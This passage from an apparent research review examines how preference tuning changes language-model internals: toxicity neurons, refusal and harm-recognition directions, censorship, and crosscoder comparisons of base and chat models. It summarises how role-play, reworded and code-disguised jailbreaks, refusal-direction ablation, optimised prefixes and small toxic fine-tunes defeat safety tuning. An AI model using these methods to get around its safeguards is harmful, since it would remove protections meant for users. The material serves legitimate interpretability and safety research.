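Lee and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drifting from the original model spreads the change thinly. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty, which might be why Jain and colleagues found localised wrappers instead. Lee and colleagues did not train a version without the penalty, so their explanation is only a hypothesis, and there are several reasons to doubt it.

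The DPO loss itself provides one restraint on how much the model changes, but it is weak at first. Each step pushes the preferred answer up and the rejected one down with a strength of β σ(−βΔ), where Δ is how much the gap between their log-probabilities has widened since training began. At the start Δ is zero and the strength is β/2, and the push fades only as Δ grows. With β at 0.1, as in this experiment, Δ must reach about 22 before the push falls to a fifth of its initial strength. For a 20-token continuation, the odds of the preferred text over the rejected text must roughly triple at every token to reach that point, so a model could change a great deal before the loss restrained it much.

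The training updates were also very small. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶, and the optimiser, RMSprop, moves each weight by roughly that much per step. Training on about 6,000 pairs in batches of four takes about 1,500 steps, so a typical weight could hardly have moved by more than 0.0015, with or without a penalty.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. They compared public models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning, and counted a weight as unchanged if its value differed by no more than 10⁻⁵. DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in Tulu 8B and 95.2% in Tulu 70B, two open chat models. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. SimPO, a method related to DPO, does not compare the model with its original version during training, so it has no penalty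 for moving away from that version. It still left 86.5% of the weights unchanged in a Llama model.

In Mukherjee and colleagues' own training runs, the penalty made little difference to how many weights changed. It mattered more whether the training text resembled what the model would already write. GPT-2 generated its own preferred continuations, so this explanation fits the toxicity experiment at least as well as the penalty does. However, Mukherjee and colleagues counted how many weights changed, not how far they moved, so the penalty may still limit the size of the changes.

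### A correction from four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, tested whether silencing toxic neurons could account for the effect of DPO in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They used the same 24,576 pairs to train GPT-2 medium and three newer base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Their learning rate was ten times higher than in the first study, but the value vectors still had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals, so the small weight changes were not limited to training at the lower rate.

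They then set the activations of each untuned model's 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO, changing nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by reducing these neurons' activations, this patch should have produced most of its effect. It produced 23.9% of the effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. When they patched only neurons that promote recognisably toxic words, of which Gemma had just three, the share was even lower.

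To find the rest of the effect, they measured how much each neuron writes along the probe's direction, which is m(v·W) when W has length one. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons had moved away from toxicity on this measure, and the rest had moved towards it. The drop in toxicity is thus the small difference between two large and nearly equal sums, the shifts away from toxicity and the shifts towards it.

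Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that had moved away from toxicity into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. The toxic neurons of the first study belong to the group with toxic value vectors and positive activations. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can also contribute to toxicity if its activation is slightly negative, because multiplying the vector by a negative number reverses its direction. Raising that activation towards zero lowers the contribution. In GPT-2, where 87% of neurons have negative activations on average, such neurons make up half of those that moved away from toxicity. In the three larger models, each of the four groups holds between a fifth and a third.

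The table shows toxicity scores for the untuned models, the tuned models, and untuned models with some activations patched. Yang and colleagues scored toxicity with Detoxify, a different classifier from the one used in the first study, so these scores can be compared only with each other.

| Model | Untuned | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons patched | All four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
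| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

Patching all four groups of neurons reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, and slightly less in Llama and Gemma. It can outperform DPO because it leaves out the neurons whose changes increase toxicity. Patching only those neurons raised toxicity in every model, to 0.853 in GPT-2. Patching the four groups also lowered GPT-2's overlap with real Wikipedia text from 0.193 to 0.170, whereas DPO did not reduce it.

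The groups themselves are not very informative, because they follow from the arithmetic. Since the value vectors barely change, a neuron can move away from toxicity only if its value vector is toxic and its activation falls, or if its value vector points away from toxicity and its activation rises. The patching results are more informative, because they show that thousands of tiny shifts along the probe's direction change what the model writes.

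A further experiment supports this without using the tuned model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by just 1% each, increasing or decreasing their size, whichever would lower toxicity. This reduced toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models, by a slight or clear margin depending on the model. The output again overlapped somewhat less with real text.

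The original account is right that DPO leaves the toxic neurons in place with their weights almost unchanged, and that it lowers toxicity through many small changes that add up. But these changes mostly act on the output directly, through neurons that no one would identify as toxic, and not mainly by keeping a few toxic neurons from firing, as the account claimed. The seven-neuron test is compatible with this, since a neuron may be able to produce toxic text without having been responsible for most of it.

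The correction also has a weakness, because it treats toxicity as one direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions in GPT-2, for curses, milder insults and sexualised terms, about three quarters of the value vectors pointed towards toxicity on one and away from it on another, and the division into four groups no longer held. "Towards" and "away" are therefore averages over different kinds of abuse, and a model could become less obscene while becoming more contemptuous.

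### Undoing the offset, and trying to erase toxicity instead

If DPO adds an offset, removing it should bring the toxicity back. In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) ran something close to this test while comparing ways to detoxify models. For each layer, they averaged the difference between the original and tuned models' activations on toxic text, then projected that direction out of the tuned model's activations as it ran.

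In GPT-2 medium, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.513 to 0.224, and the projection raised it to 0.315, about a third of the way back. In Gemma-2B, DPO had lowered toxicity from 0.486 to 0.244, and the projection raised it only to 0.248. These results count against the simplest version of the offset explanation, in which the model's new politeness is one constant shift per layer. They don't refute that version, because projecting out a direction sets the stream's component along it to zero instead of restoring the original value.

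Other attacks on the GPT-2 model worked better. Fine-tuning on ten toxic examples raised the toxicity score from 0.224 to 0.357. A prefix optimised to make the tuned model's activations resemble the original's raised it to 0.660, higher than before DPO. GPT-2 had clearly kept its ability to write toxic text. The same attacks recovered less of this ability in Gemma, where the scores reached 0.304 and 0.269 respectively.

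Sepahvand and colleagues propose REPO, a training objective that targets activations instead of output probabilities. REPO trains a small network to detect toxic text from each token's activations, and trains the language model to prevent this while keeping its predictions on harmless text the same. In GPT-2, REPO changed the activations of the most toxic neurons much more than DPO did. DPO's changes were weaker and spread over more tokens and layers, but were also largest in neurons aligned with or against toxicity.

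After REPO training, GPT-2 medium had a toxicity score of 0.206, which the optimised prefix barely changed (0.208). However, ten toxic examples raised the score to 0.294, and projecting out the average difference raised it to 0.308. REPO is more robust than DPO, but it does not strictly remove the toxic behaviour.

### Six preference methods compared

DPO is only one way to train on preferences, and other methods may have different effects inside a model. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) applied six methods to three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The methods were DPO, SimPO, GRPO, PPO (the classic reinforcement learning method with a reward model), KTO (which learns from single answers marked good or bad) and ORPO (which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning).

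They trained the models on UltraFeedback, a collection of answers with AI ratings of their quality. They then trained a probe at every layer to predict from the activations which of two answers was preferred. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

| Method | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |
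| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |

KTO and GRPO made preferences easier to read from the activations, while PPO and SimPO had almost no effect. DPO and ORPO made them harder to read in Llama and Qwen but not in SmolLM. Crosscoder results suggest that DPO and ORPO both keep most of the features the model had before preference training, but that DPO rotates many of them to new directions, whereas ORPO tends to weaken them.

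SimPO has no penalty, and Sinha and colleagues set GRPO's penalty to zero. SimPO still changed the model's internals less than DPO did, which is evidence against the idea that the penalty keeps them stable.

The comparison between methods is not entirely fair, though. ORPO ran at ten times the learning rate of DPO and badly damaged the Llama model, whose average score on a general benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, so ORPO's weaker features in that model may only reflect the damage. The probes also used each method's own version of the dataset, which may account for some of KTO's lead. Around 95% of the crosscoders' latents never became active, and the team did no ablation or patching to test whether the changed features affect behaviour.

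The study also provides little evidence about whether the offset in GPT-2 is typical. Sinha and colleagues trained only small additions to the attention weights, so the MLP value vectors that produced much of GPT-2's offset could not change. Their "before" models had already been instruction-tuned, which had presumably made them much more polite than the base models. The published checkpoints of OLMo, an open model, allow a comparison that starts earlier. Most importantly, the probes measured which answer a rater would prefer, and most preferences in such data concern how helpful or accurate an answer is. A method that makes good answers easier to tell from mediocre ones may not change the mechanisms that produce insults.

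## Recognising harm and refusing it as separate signals in chat models

The toxicity experiments measured how politely a model continues a text. Chat models avoid much harmful output by declining the request instead. A refusal doesn't show whether the model has lost the ability to write the harmful answer or has only learned when not to use it.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a paper on testing models with encoded prompts, distinguishes two reasons a model may fail to refuse a harmful request. It may not have recognised the harm, or it may have recognised the harm without this leading to a refusal. The first fault calls for more or better safety data and the second for repairing the link between recognition and refusal, but refusal rates look the same in both cases.

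### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in the residual stream controls refusal in many open chat models. They found it by subtracting the mean activation for harmless requests from the mean for harmful ones, both taken at a token just after the user's request. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of requests share, such as being instructions in English.

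Removing this direction stops chat models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones, as Du and colleagues also saw. Arditi and colleagues used such interventions to select their direction. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* treats this as a stricter criterion than how well a direction separates harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Ablation adds nothing to the model, so a competent harmful answer after ablation would show that the ability to produce it had survived tuning. Steering along random directions can also weaken refusal, so random controls matter here.

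Describing refusal as a single direction is probably an overstatement. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites later work, including a study by Pan and colleagues (2025), which finds that refusal spans several directions, some of them tied to role-play or hypothetical framing. This is compatible with the single-direction finding, since a behaviour that depends on several directions may still fail when one of them is missing.

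The direction produced by the subtraction could represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two, because the harmful requests are mostly the ones that the model refuses.

### Harm at one token, refusal at another

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated recognising harm from refusing it by comparing two positions in the prompt, the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the fixed markers that close the user's turn.

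*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* examines cases where models mistakenly accepted harmful requests or refused harmless ones, because only in these cases do harm and refusal differ. At the end of the instruction, activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for other harmful requests, and activations for refused harmless requests were close to those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Among the neighbouring tokens examined, only the last token of the instruction grouped both kinds of mistake by harm in every model.

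The researchers acknowledge another possible explanation for the grouping at the end of the prompt. The model may have misclassified the harmfulness of the requests it handled wrongly, in which case the activations there still reflect harm, but inaccurately. To test this, they took a direction from each position and used it to steer chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Both directions made the models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two directions.

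One test separates the two signals by making agreement the correct response to harm. The prompt describes what a user wants, such as making a cake, and asks whether this could cause harm. The model should answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. The models normally answered "No" for the cake. Adding the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction did not.

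The result for the harm direction is convincing, because a direction that merely made models decline would not produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer about the cake and a typical word of refusal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, the user wants to make a bomb, and the refusal direction changes the correct "Certainly" to "No". So this direction seems to promote words of refusal whatever the question, and the test cannot show whether the model's assessment of harm stayed the same. In an online exchange about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers said that without the prescribed answer words, a steered model may ignore the question and decline.

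In Llama 2, the directions for recognising harm and refusing it have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so moving the residual stream ten units along one moves it about one unit along the other.

Zhao and colleagues also examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions. The models no longer refused, but their harm signal remained largely unchanged, so a developer could still use it to detect harmful requests. A detector based on this signal in Qwen2 correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to spot unsafe content.

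### What happens to both signals in a jailbreak

Chua and colleagues measured the harm-recognition and refusal signals in both prompts and answers. They computed one direction per signal from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, and a second pair from the first 32 tokens of the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two prompt directions are most similar around layer 12 and diverge in layers 20 to 28. In Qwen-2.5-7B, their cosine similarity stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network.

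In Llama, role-play jailbreaks activated the harm direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Jailbreaks that reworded the request activated the refusal direction but suppressed the harm direction, leaving a weaker harm signal than harmless prompts did. Requests disguised as code activated neither direction. Once the model was answering, however, the harm signal was strong for role-play and reworded requests and moderate for those disguised as code. Chua and colleagues conclude that models detect harmful content while writing it, too late to change their response.

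The models may "register" harm only in a weak sense. The harm direction for answers comes from comparing harmful answers with benign ones, which also differ in topic, so it might respond to a history of poisoning as well as to instructions for it. The reworded prompts are also hard to reconcile with the idea of a refusal switch, because the models complied even though the refusal direction was active.

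Chua and colleagues report a similar structure in five model families, but the degree of separation at the prompt varied between them. In Qwen, the two answer directions largely overlapped, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

The HARC training method rewards the model for activating the harm and refusal directions together on harmful requests. This should help if the harm signal is present but poorly connected to refusal, and it did. Across four jailbreaks, the average success rate fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen. Ordinary supervised training on the same prompts reduced the rates to 15.7% in Llama and 25.7% in Qwen. It also made Llama refuse 23.9% of the harmless requests in one test, compared with 3.5% after HARC. The code disguise, which gave HARC little harm signal to work with, still succeeded 29% of the time in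 Llama.

HARC did not remove the harmful ability. Further training on about 160 harmful examples broke the protection.

### Recognition without a wish to harm

Base models also have the harm signal, which suggests that tuning does not create it. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested 12 models in base, instruction-tuned and refusal-removed versions. A direction fitted to 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples separated the two kinds of request in all three versions, with an average AUC of 0.982. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.

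*Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, an exploratory study, traced harmfulness directions through the training of Olmo 3 7B. Directions from late in pretraining steered the finished chat model modestly, while those from any post-training checkpoint steered it much more effectively. This suggests that the model learns to tell harmful requests from harmless ones during pretraining, and that post-training changes this distinction or ties it more closely to behaviour. The result also fits evidence that refusal reuses features of the base model.

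The harm signal is a kind of knowledge. A model that answers harmful requests competently once the refusal direction is removed shows ability, and it also shows a readiness to follow instructions, which post-training rewards for nearly every other request. None of these amounts to a hidden tendency to cause harm that nobody asked for.

An experimenter looking for a malicious tendency in a model would have to disable refusal and then look for harmful replies to ordinary requests. If the model still gave a good cake recipe when asked, we would have little reason to think it malicious. Refusal experiments mostly score replies to harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about malice. Even a model's understanding of harm and its ability to produce it may be partly separate, since pruning experiments suggest that they depend on different weights.

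### Detection, routing and output

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) extends the distinction between recognition and refusal into a general three-stage account. Detection means a probe can read a concept from the model's activations. Routing is the learned process that links the concept to a policy, such as answering, refusing or presenting an official line. Output is the resulting text. Frank infers routing from interventions and does not claim to have located it in the network.

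The test case is political censorship in nine open models from five developers. It is convenient because the historical facts are known and models respond to the same questions very differently.

High probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that a model detects politically sensitive prompts. Frank trained probes on 48 prompts, each represented by thousands of numbers, and they separated sensitive prompts from controls perfectly, but in Qwen3-8B they did equally well with randomly shuffled labels. In a harder test, Frank trained the probes on five sensitive topics and tested them on a sixth. Accuracy at the best layer was still 94% to 100% in eight models, which suggests that these models represent political sensitivity in general.

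To test routing, Frank subtracted the political direction in four models. According to the abstract, this removed censorship and produced accurate answers in three of them, but the counts are less impressive. Of the 32 answers in the multi-model panel, 15 were accurate and 5 partly accurate before the intervention, while 17 were accurate and 7 partly accurate afterwards. Removing the safety refusal direction instead gave 14 accurate and 11 partly accurate answers, so the gain was hardly specific to the political direction.

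The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, began to confuse events and wrote about Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen. It gave a wrong event in 39% of its answers and a wrong date in another 20%. Frank concludes that this model's political direction also carries factual knowledge. The strength of the intervention offers another explanation. The formula was

x′ = x − α(x·v)v

where v is the political direction with length one. Setting α to 1 removes the direction, but Frank used values from 2 to 20. At α = 8, which eliminated refusals, the part of x along v becomes −7 times its original size. So large a push in the opposite direction might well scramble facts that had nothing to do with censorship.

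Frank ran controls with directions for sentiment and formality and with a random direction. The largest change in refusal rate from any of these was an increase of 8.3 percentage points, from 3 refusals in 48 prompts to 7. The political direction's effect depended heavily on how Frank computed it. A direction computed from Tiananmen prompts alone reduced refusals on that topic from about 100% to zero, but one computed from eight topics reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals only from 23.6% to about 18.4%.

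A comparison between languages is better evidence for routing, since it involves no intervention. GLM-Z1, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, gave detailed and accurate answers to all 32 sensitive questions in English. In Chinese it refused 3 of 16, including questions about Tiananmen. It had clearly kept the knowledge, and the language of the question affected whether the model used it.

Frank presents Yi-1.5-9B, a model from 01.AI, as the cleanest example of detection without routing. Probes detected political content in Yi, but the model refused none of the sensitive questions in English and 6.2% of them in Chinese. Its political and safety directions were almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.06. Frank infers that post-training never gave Yi a policy for acting on what it detects.

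The evidence for Yi is thin, though. Frank excluded the model from the main results because of problems with the data, and it does not appear in the test with held-out topics. The remaining evidence is probe accuracy of a kind that Frank shows to be uninformative. The unrelated directions don't strengthen it, because Qwen3-8B also has them and does censor.

A model that never refuses may still censor its answers. Qwen3.5-4B refused none of the 16 Chinese prompts but received the maximum score of 5 for following the party line. The judge was another AI model, which reported evasion about three times as often as a human rater did in a related task. Even so, a test that counted only refusals would have missed this behaviour. Frank gives no such score for Yi.

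### Answers that no longer reflect the representation

If routing is separate from detection, tuning should be able to change a model's answers while leaving the relevant information in place. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on a question unrelated to harm, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The study compared six base models with their post-trained versions and measured how well their answers separated the two kinds of text:

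d′ = √2 × z(AUC)

The AUC is the probability that an AI text gets a higher "AI" score than a human one, and z converts that probability to a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the model does no better than chance, and a negative value means it tends to score human texts higher than AI ones.

Probes reached a median d′ of 3.70 on summaries of textbook chapters, which is almost perfect. The answers had a far lower d′, and post-training lowered it by a further 0.34 on average across the model families and three sets of texts. In Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model, supervised fine-tuning lowered the answers' d′ on the summaries from 0.43 to −0.04, equivalent to a fall in AUC from about 0.62 to 0.49.

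To find where the change arose, Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of Apertus to the upper layers of another. The second judgement in the table is whether a negated statement, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", is true. Fine-tuning corrected the model's answers, although probes could already read the truth perfectly from the base model.

| Apertus model (32 layers) | d′ for authorship | d′ for negated statements |
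|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.87 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | −0.04 | 4.15 |
| First 8 layers from base, rest fine-tuned | 0.59 | 4.15 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, rest from base | −0.50 | 1.21 |

For authorship, eight early layers from the base model were enough to restore the original performance, and eight from the fine-tuned model to destroy it. For negation, most of the change came from layers 9 to 16. Tuning therefore changed more than the last step before the answer. However, some of the stitched models did better or worse than both sources, so the table shows which layers can carry the change, but not necessarily where the network computes it.

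Activation patching located the effect more precisely. At layer 16 in Apertus, replacing the activations at the text did not change the authorship judgement, whereas replacing those at the question and answer cue after the text transferred the whole effect. In lower layers, replacing the activations at the text transferred part of it. By the middle of the network, then, tuning had mainly changed what information the model took from the text when processing the question.

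Laubrock then tried to control the change by training OLMo 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts. The labels raised d′ on separate newspaper articles from −0.06 to 2.18. On short chat messages, d′ fell from 0.04 to −0.58, although a probe could still separate them with a d′ of 1.32. The model relied on the signs that identified AI-written news, even though they indicated the opposite in chat messages. Safety training on a narrow range of requests could conceivably fail in the same way, by teaching a model to refuse based on signs of harm that are misleading in other kinds of request.

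### Forbidding a concept in the prompt

A model may have to keep a concept active in order to avoid it. People have a similar difficulty when they try not to think of a white bear. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked for this effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model tasks such as describing an arctic landscape, and either left the prompt unchanged, asked the model to include a white bear, or told it not to mention one. They did this for 17 concepts and used probes to measure how strongly each was present.

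In the first layer, averaged over all tokens, the probe score was 0.16 when the prompt didn't mention the concept, 0.79 when it forbade the concept and 0.76 when it asked for it. Much of this is expected, because the prompt contains the words "white bear" in both of the latter cases. But the score was still 0.66 when the prompt forbade the concept only by describing it as a large white mammal of the Arctic. At the last token, the effect of a direct ban peaked in the first few layers and then faded.

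Across most layers and measures, the forbidden concept was easier to read than one the prompt never mentioned but harder to read than a requested one. Forbidding the concept therefore did not make it more active than requesting it, which a true white bear effect would require. Texts written under the ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than texts from prompts that never mentioned it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale.

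These results concern instructions in a prompt, and safety tuning works differently. A ban in a prompt has to name or describe what it forbids, but a tuned model may have no reason to represent a harmful topic until a user brings it up. Ramnauth and Scassellati also did not remove the concept's representation, so it is unclear whether the model needs that representation to obey the ban.

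## Comparing the features of base and chat models

The refusal experiments begin with a concept the researcher has already chosen, whereas model diffing, the comparison of a model's internals before and after tuning, can cover thousands of features at once. If tuning erased a harmful pattern, some features should exist only in the base model. If it added safety mechanisms, some features should exist only in the chat model. If it mostly repurposed existing features, the two models should share nearly all their features but activate them on different text.

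### One dictionary for two models

A crosscoder takes the activations of both models at the same layer on the same text. From the two together it computes a single strength f for each latent, then rebuilds each model's activations using separate directions:

h_base ≈ f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + f₃b₃ + …

h_chat ≈ f₁c₁ + f₂c₂ + f₃c₃ + …

Each latent has a base direction b and a chat direction c. Since f is the same in both lines, for a latent to matter to only one model, its direction in the other must be close to zero. Anthropic's researchers, who introduced the method in 2024, interpreted such latents as concepts that only one model has.

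Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, tested this reading on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and its chat version. They scored each latent by the lengths of its two directions:

Δ = ½ × [ (‖c‖ − ‖b‖) / max(‖c‖, ‖b‖) + 1 ]

A latent scores 0.5 when b and c have equal lengths. If c has length 1 and b has length 0.1, the score is ½ × (0.9 + 1) = 0.95. The team counted latents above 0.9 as chat-only, those below 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared.

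With the original training method, a crosscoder of 73,728 latents at the middle layer gave 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only ones and 53,569 shared ones. Most of the chat-only latents were artefacts, so their count overstates how many new features chat tuning created.

### How the L1 penalty creates false differences

Crosscoder training needs some pressure to keep most latents inactive. The original method adds an L1 penalty to the reconstruction error, which for each latent is proportional to

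f × (‖b‖ + ‖c‖)

This penalty can make a shared concept look exclusive to the chat model in two ways, one of which Minder and colleagues call Complete Shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 3 units to the chat model's activations and 0.9 units to the base model's. In a simplified crosscoder with squared error and a penalty of 2 per unit, the best reconstruction s of a true contribution t minimises (t − s)² + 2s, which gives s = t − 1, or zero if t is below 1. The chat contribution shrinks from 3 to 2 and the base contribution from 0.9 to 0. The latent then counts as chat-only, although the base model has the concept too.

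The other artefact, Latent Decoupling, arises because the penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two exclusive ones. If a concept has strength 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model, the penalty for a shared latent is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. The penalty for a chat-only latent and a base-only latent with the same directions is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. The pair also rebuilds the activations equally well, so the loss is no lower for the shared latent. The team found 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, which suggests that both models had the concept but used it at different times.

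To catch both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. For each chat-only latent, they find the multiple β that minimises

Σ ‖β f(x) c − y(x)‖²

over many texts x. The target y is either the part of a model's activations that the other latents leave unexplained, which exposes Complete Shrinkage, or the crosscoder's reconstruction, which exposes Latent Decoupling. They compute β for both models and divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near zero means that the latent is specific to the chat model on those texts, and a ratio near one means that it is just as present in the base model. In the shrinkage example the ratio is 0.9 / 3 = 0.3, which is above their cut-off of 0.2 for the unexplained part, so the latent no longer counts as chat-specific. Most of the 3,176 latents failed the test on one target or the other.

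To fix this, the team replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of text, here an average of 100 per token. BatchTopK does not penalise long directions, which removes the cause of Complete Shrinkage. It also discourages splitting a concept in two, because that takes up two of the available places where a shared latent would take one. The new crosscoder had 134 chat-only latents, 5 base-only ones and 62,373 shared ones, and most of the chat-only latents passed Latent Scaling. The team saw the same artefacts and improvement in two Llama 3 models.

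The drop from 3,176 to 134 understates how much is new in the chat model. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, more passed Latent Scaling than in the L1 crosscoder, whatever the threshold. Many features are evidently much stronger in the chat model without reaching a Δ of 0.9. BatchTopK is also biased towards shared latents. It selects a shared latent that cuts the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only latent that cuts it by 1.0 in one model, so it may leave out features that matter only to the chat model.

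### Several latents for refusal

The surviving chat-only latents are fairly easy to interpret. One responds when a user makes a false claim, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas. Another responds to questions about the model's own feelings. Several concern refusal. The table shows how strongly four of these refusal latents respond to four prompts.

| Latent's apparent meaning | "How to build a bomb?" | "Why are men so evil?" | Dislike of French people | "Should sex hurt?" |
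|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for harmful instructions | 75.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful content in the user's message | 77.2 | 14.5 | 20.1 | 0 |
| Stereotypes about race or gender | 0 | 53.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| Sensitive topics in general | 64.9 | 55.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |

Adding either of two such latents to the activations for "How do I make cheese?" changed the chat model's answer. With the harmful-instructions latent, the model refused to provide instructions, citing safety, but then gave some general information. With the stereotype latent at five times its highest normal strength, the answer began with a warning that stereotypes are harmful, then discussed cheese. The chat model therefore seems to refuse for different reasons, which a single refusal direction would average together.

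About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Their absence from the base model is less surprising because pretraining teaches a base model little about those markers, and a chat model has to store information about the conversation somewhere before it answers.

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the chat model's behaviour the latents account for. They added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer this brought the predictions to the chat model's own. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the top 3,176 BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed 6%. The full dictionary closed 78% near the start and 59% over whole answers. But over whole answers, the part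 of the chat activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did.

The dictionary therefore leaves out much of what makes the chat model different. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports better results from an ordinary SAE trained only on the difference between the two models' activations, h_chat − h_base. This SAE closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. It also produced many more chat-specific latents, so any count of new features depends heavily on the method.

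More fundamentally, a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new feature from one that the base model already had but used on different texts. Latent Scaling compares the two models only on texts where the latent fires. Suppose the base model has a direction for declining requests but uses it only in dialogue from novels. When a user asks for a bomb recipe, the direction would be absent from the base model's activations, so the latent would appear chat-specific. Minder and colleagues looked for near-duplicates of their BatchTopK chat-only latents among latents with a Δ below 0.6 and found none with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This is some evidence that the chat-only latents are new, but the search can only rule out duplicates that the dictionary contains.

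### Base-model dictionaries in chat models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) train SAEs on base models alone and test how well those SAEs describe the chat models. If tuning mainly changes when existing features activate, which they call feature drift, the base-model SAEs should still work.

The tests covered base and chat versions of six Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, at three depths in each. Switching from web text to chat text made the reconstructions of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the base models about 5% worse, even when the activations still came from the base model. Switching to the chat model's activations made them only another 2 to 3% worse. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than those transferred from the base models. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text rather than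 from tuning. The Qwen models showed hardly any loss, perhaps because their pretraining data already contained many conversations.

Individual features also carry over. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that a base-model SAE latent for detecting faulty code still worked after instruction tuning. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 0.821 to 0.772. The deepest layers may be an exception. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), which studies a language model that generates text by diffusion, base SAEs transferred well to the tuned model at every depth tested except the deepest. Galichin and colleagues tested no layers beyond about three quarters of the model's depth.

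A base SAE could also transfer simply because tuning barely changes the activations. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues looked only at tokens where the base and chat activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, which were 13% to 17% of tokens depending on depth. They computed

explained ratio = error of the base SAE on h_chat / squared distance between h_chat and h_base

intersection ratio = latents active in both models / latents active in either

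The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the base SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat activations than the base model's own activations were. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. Each model activates 100 latents per token from the same dictionary, so only about 18 to 67 of them were shared on these tokens.

The result supports feature drift less strongly than it first appears to. The tokens were chosen because their activations differ, so we would expect them to activate different latents. And an explained ratio of 0.7 means that the SAE's remaining error was 70% as large as the whole difference between the models. Some of that error is the usual imprecision of SAEs, but much of it could come from directions that the base dictionary lacks.

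### Rebuilding the refusal direction from old features

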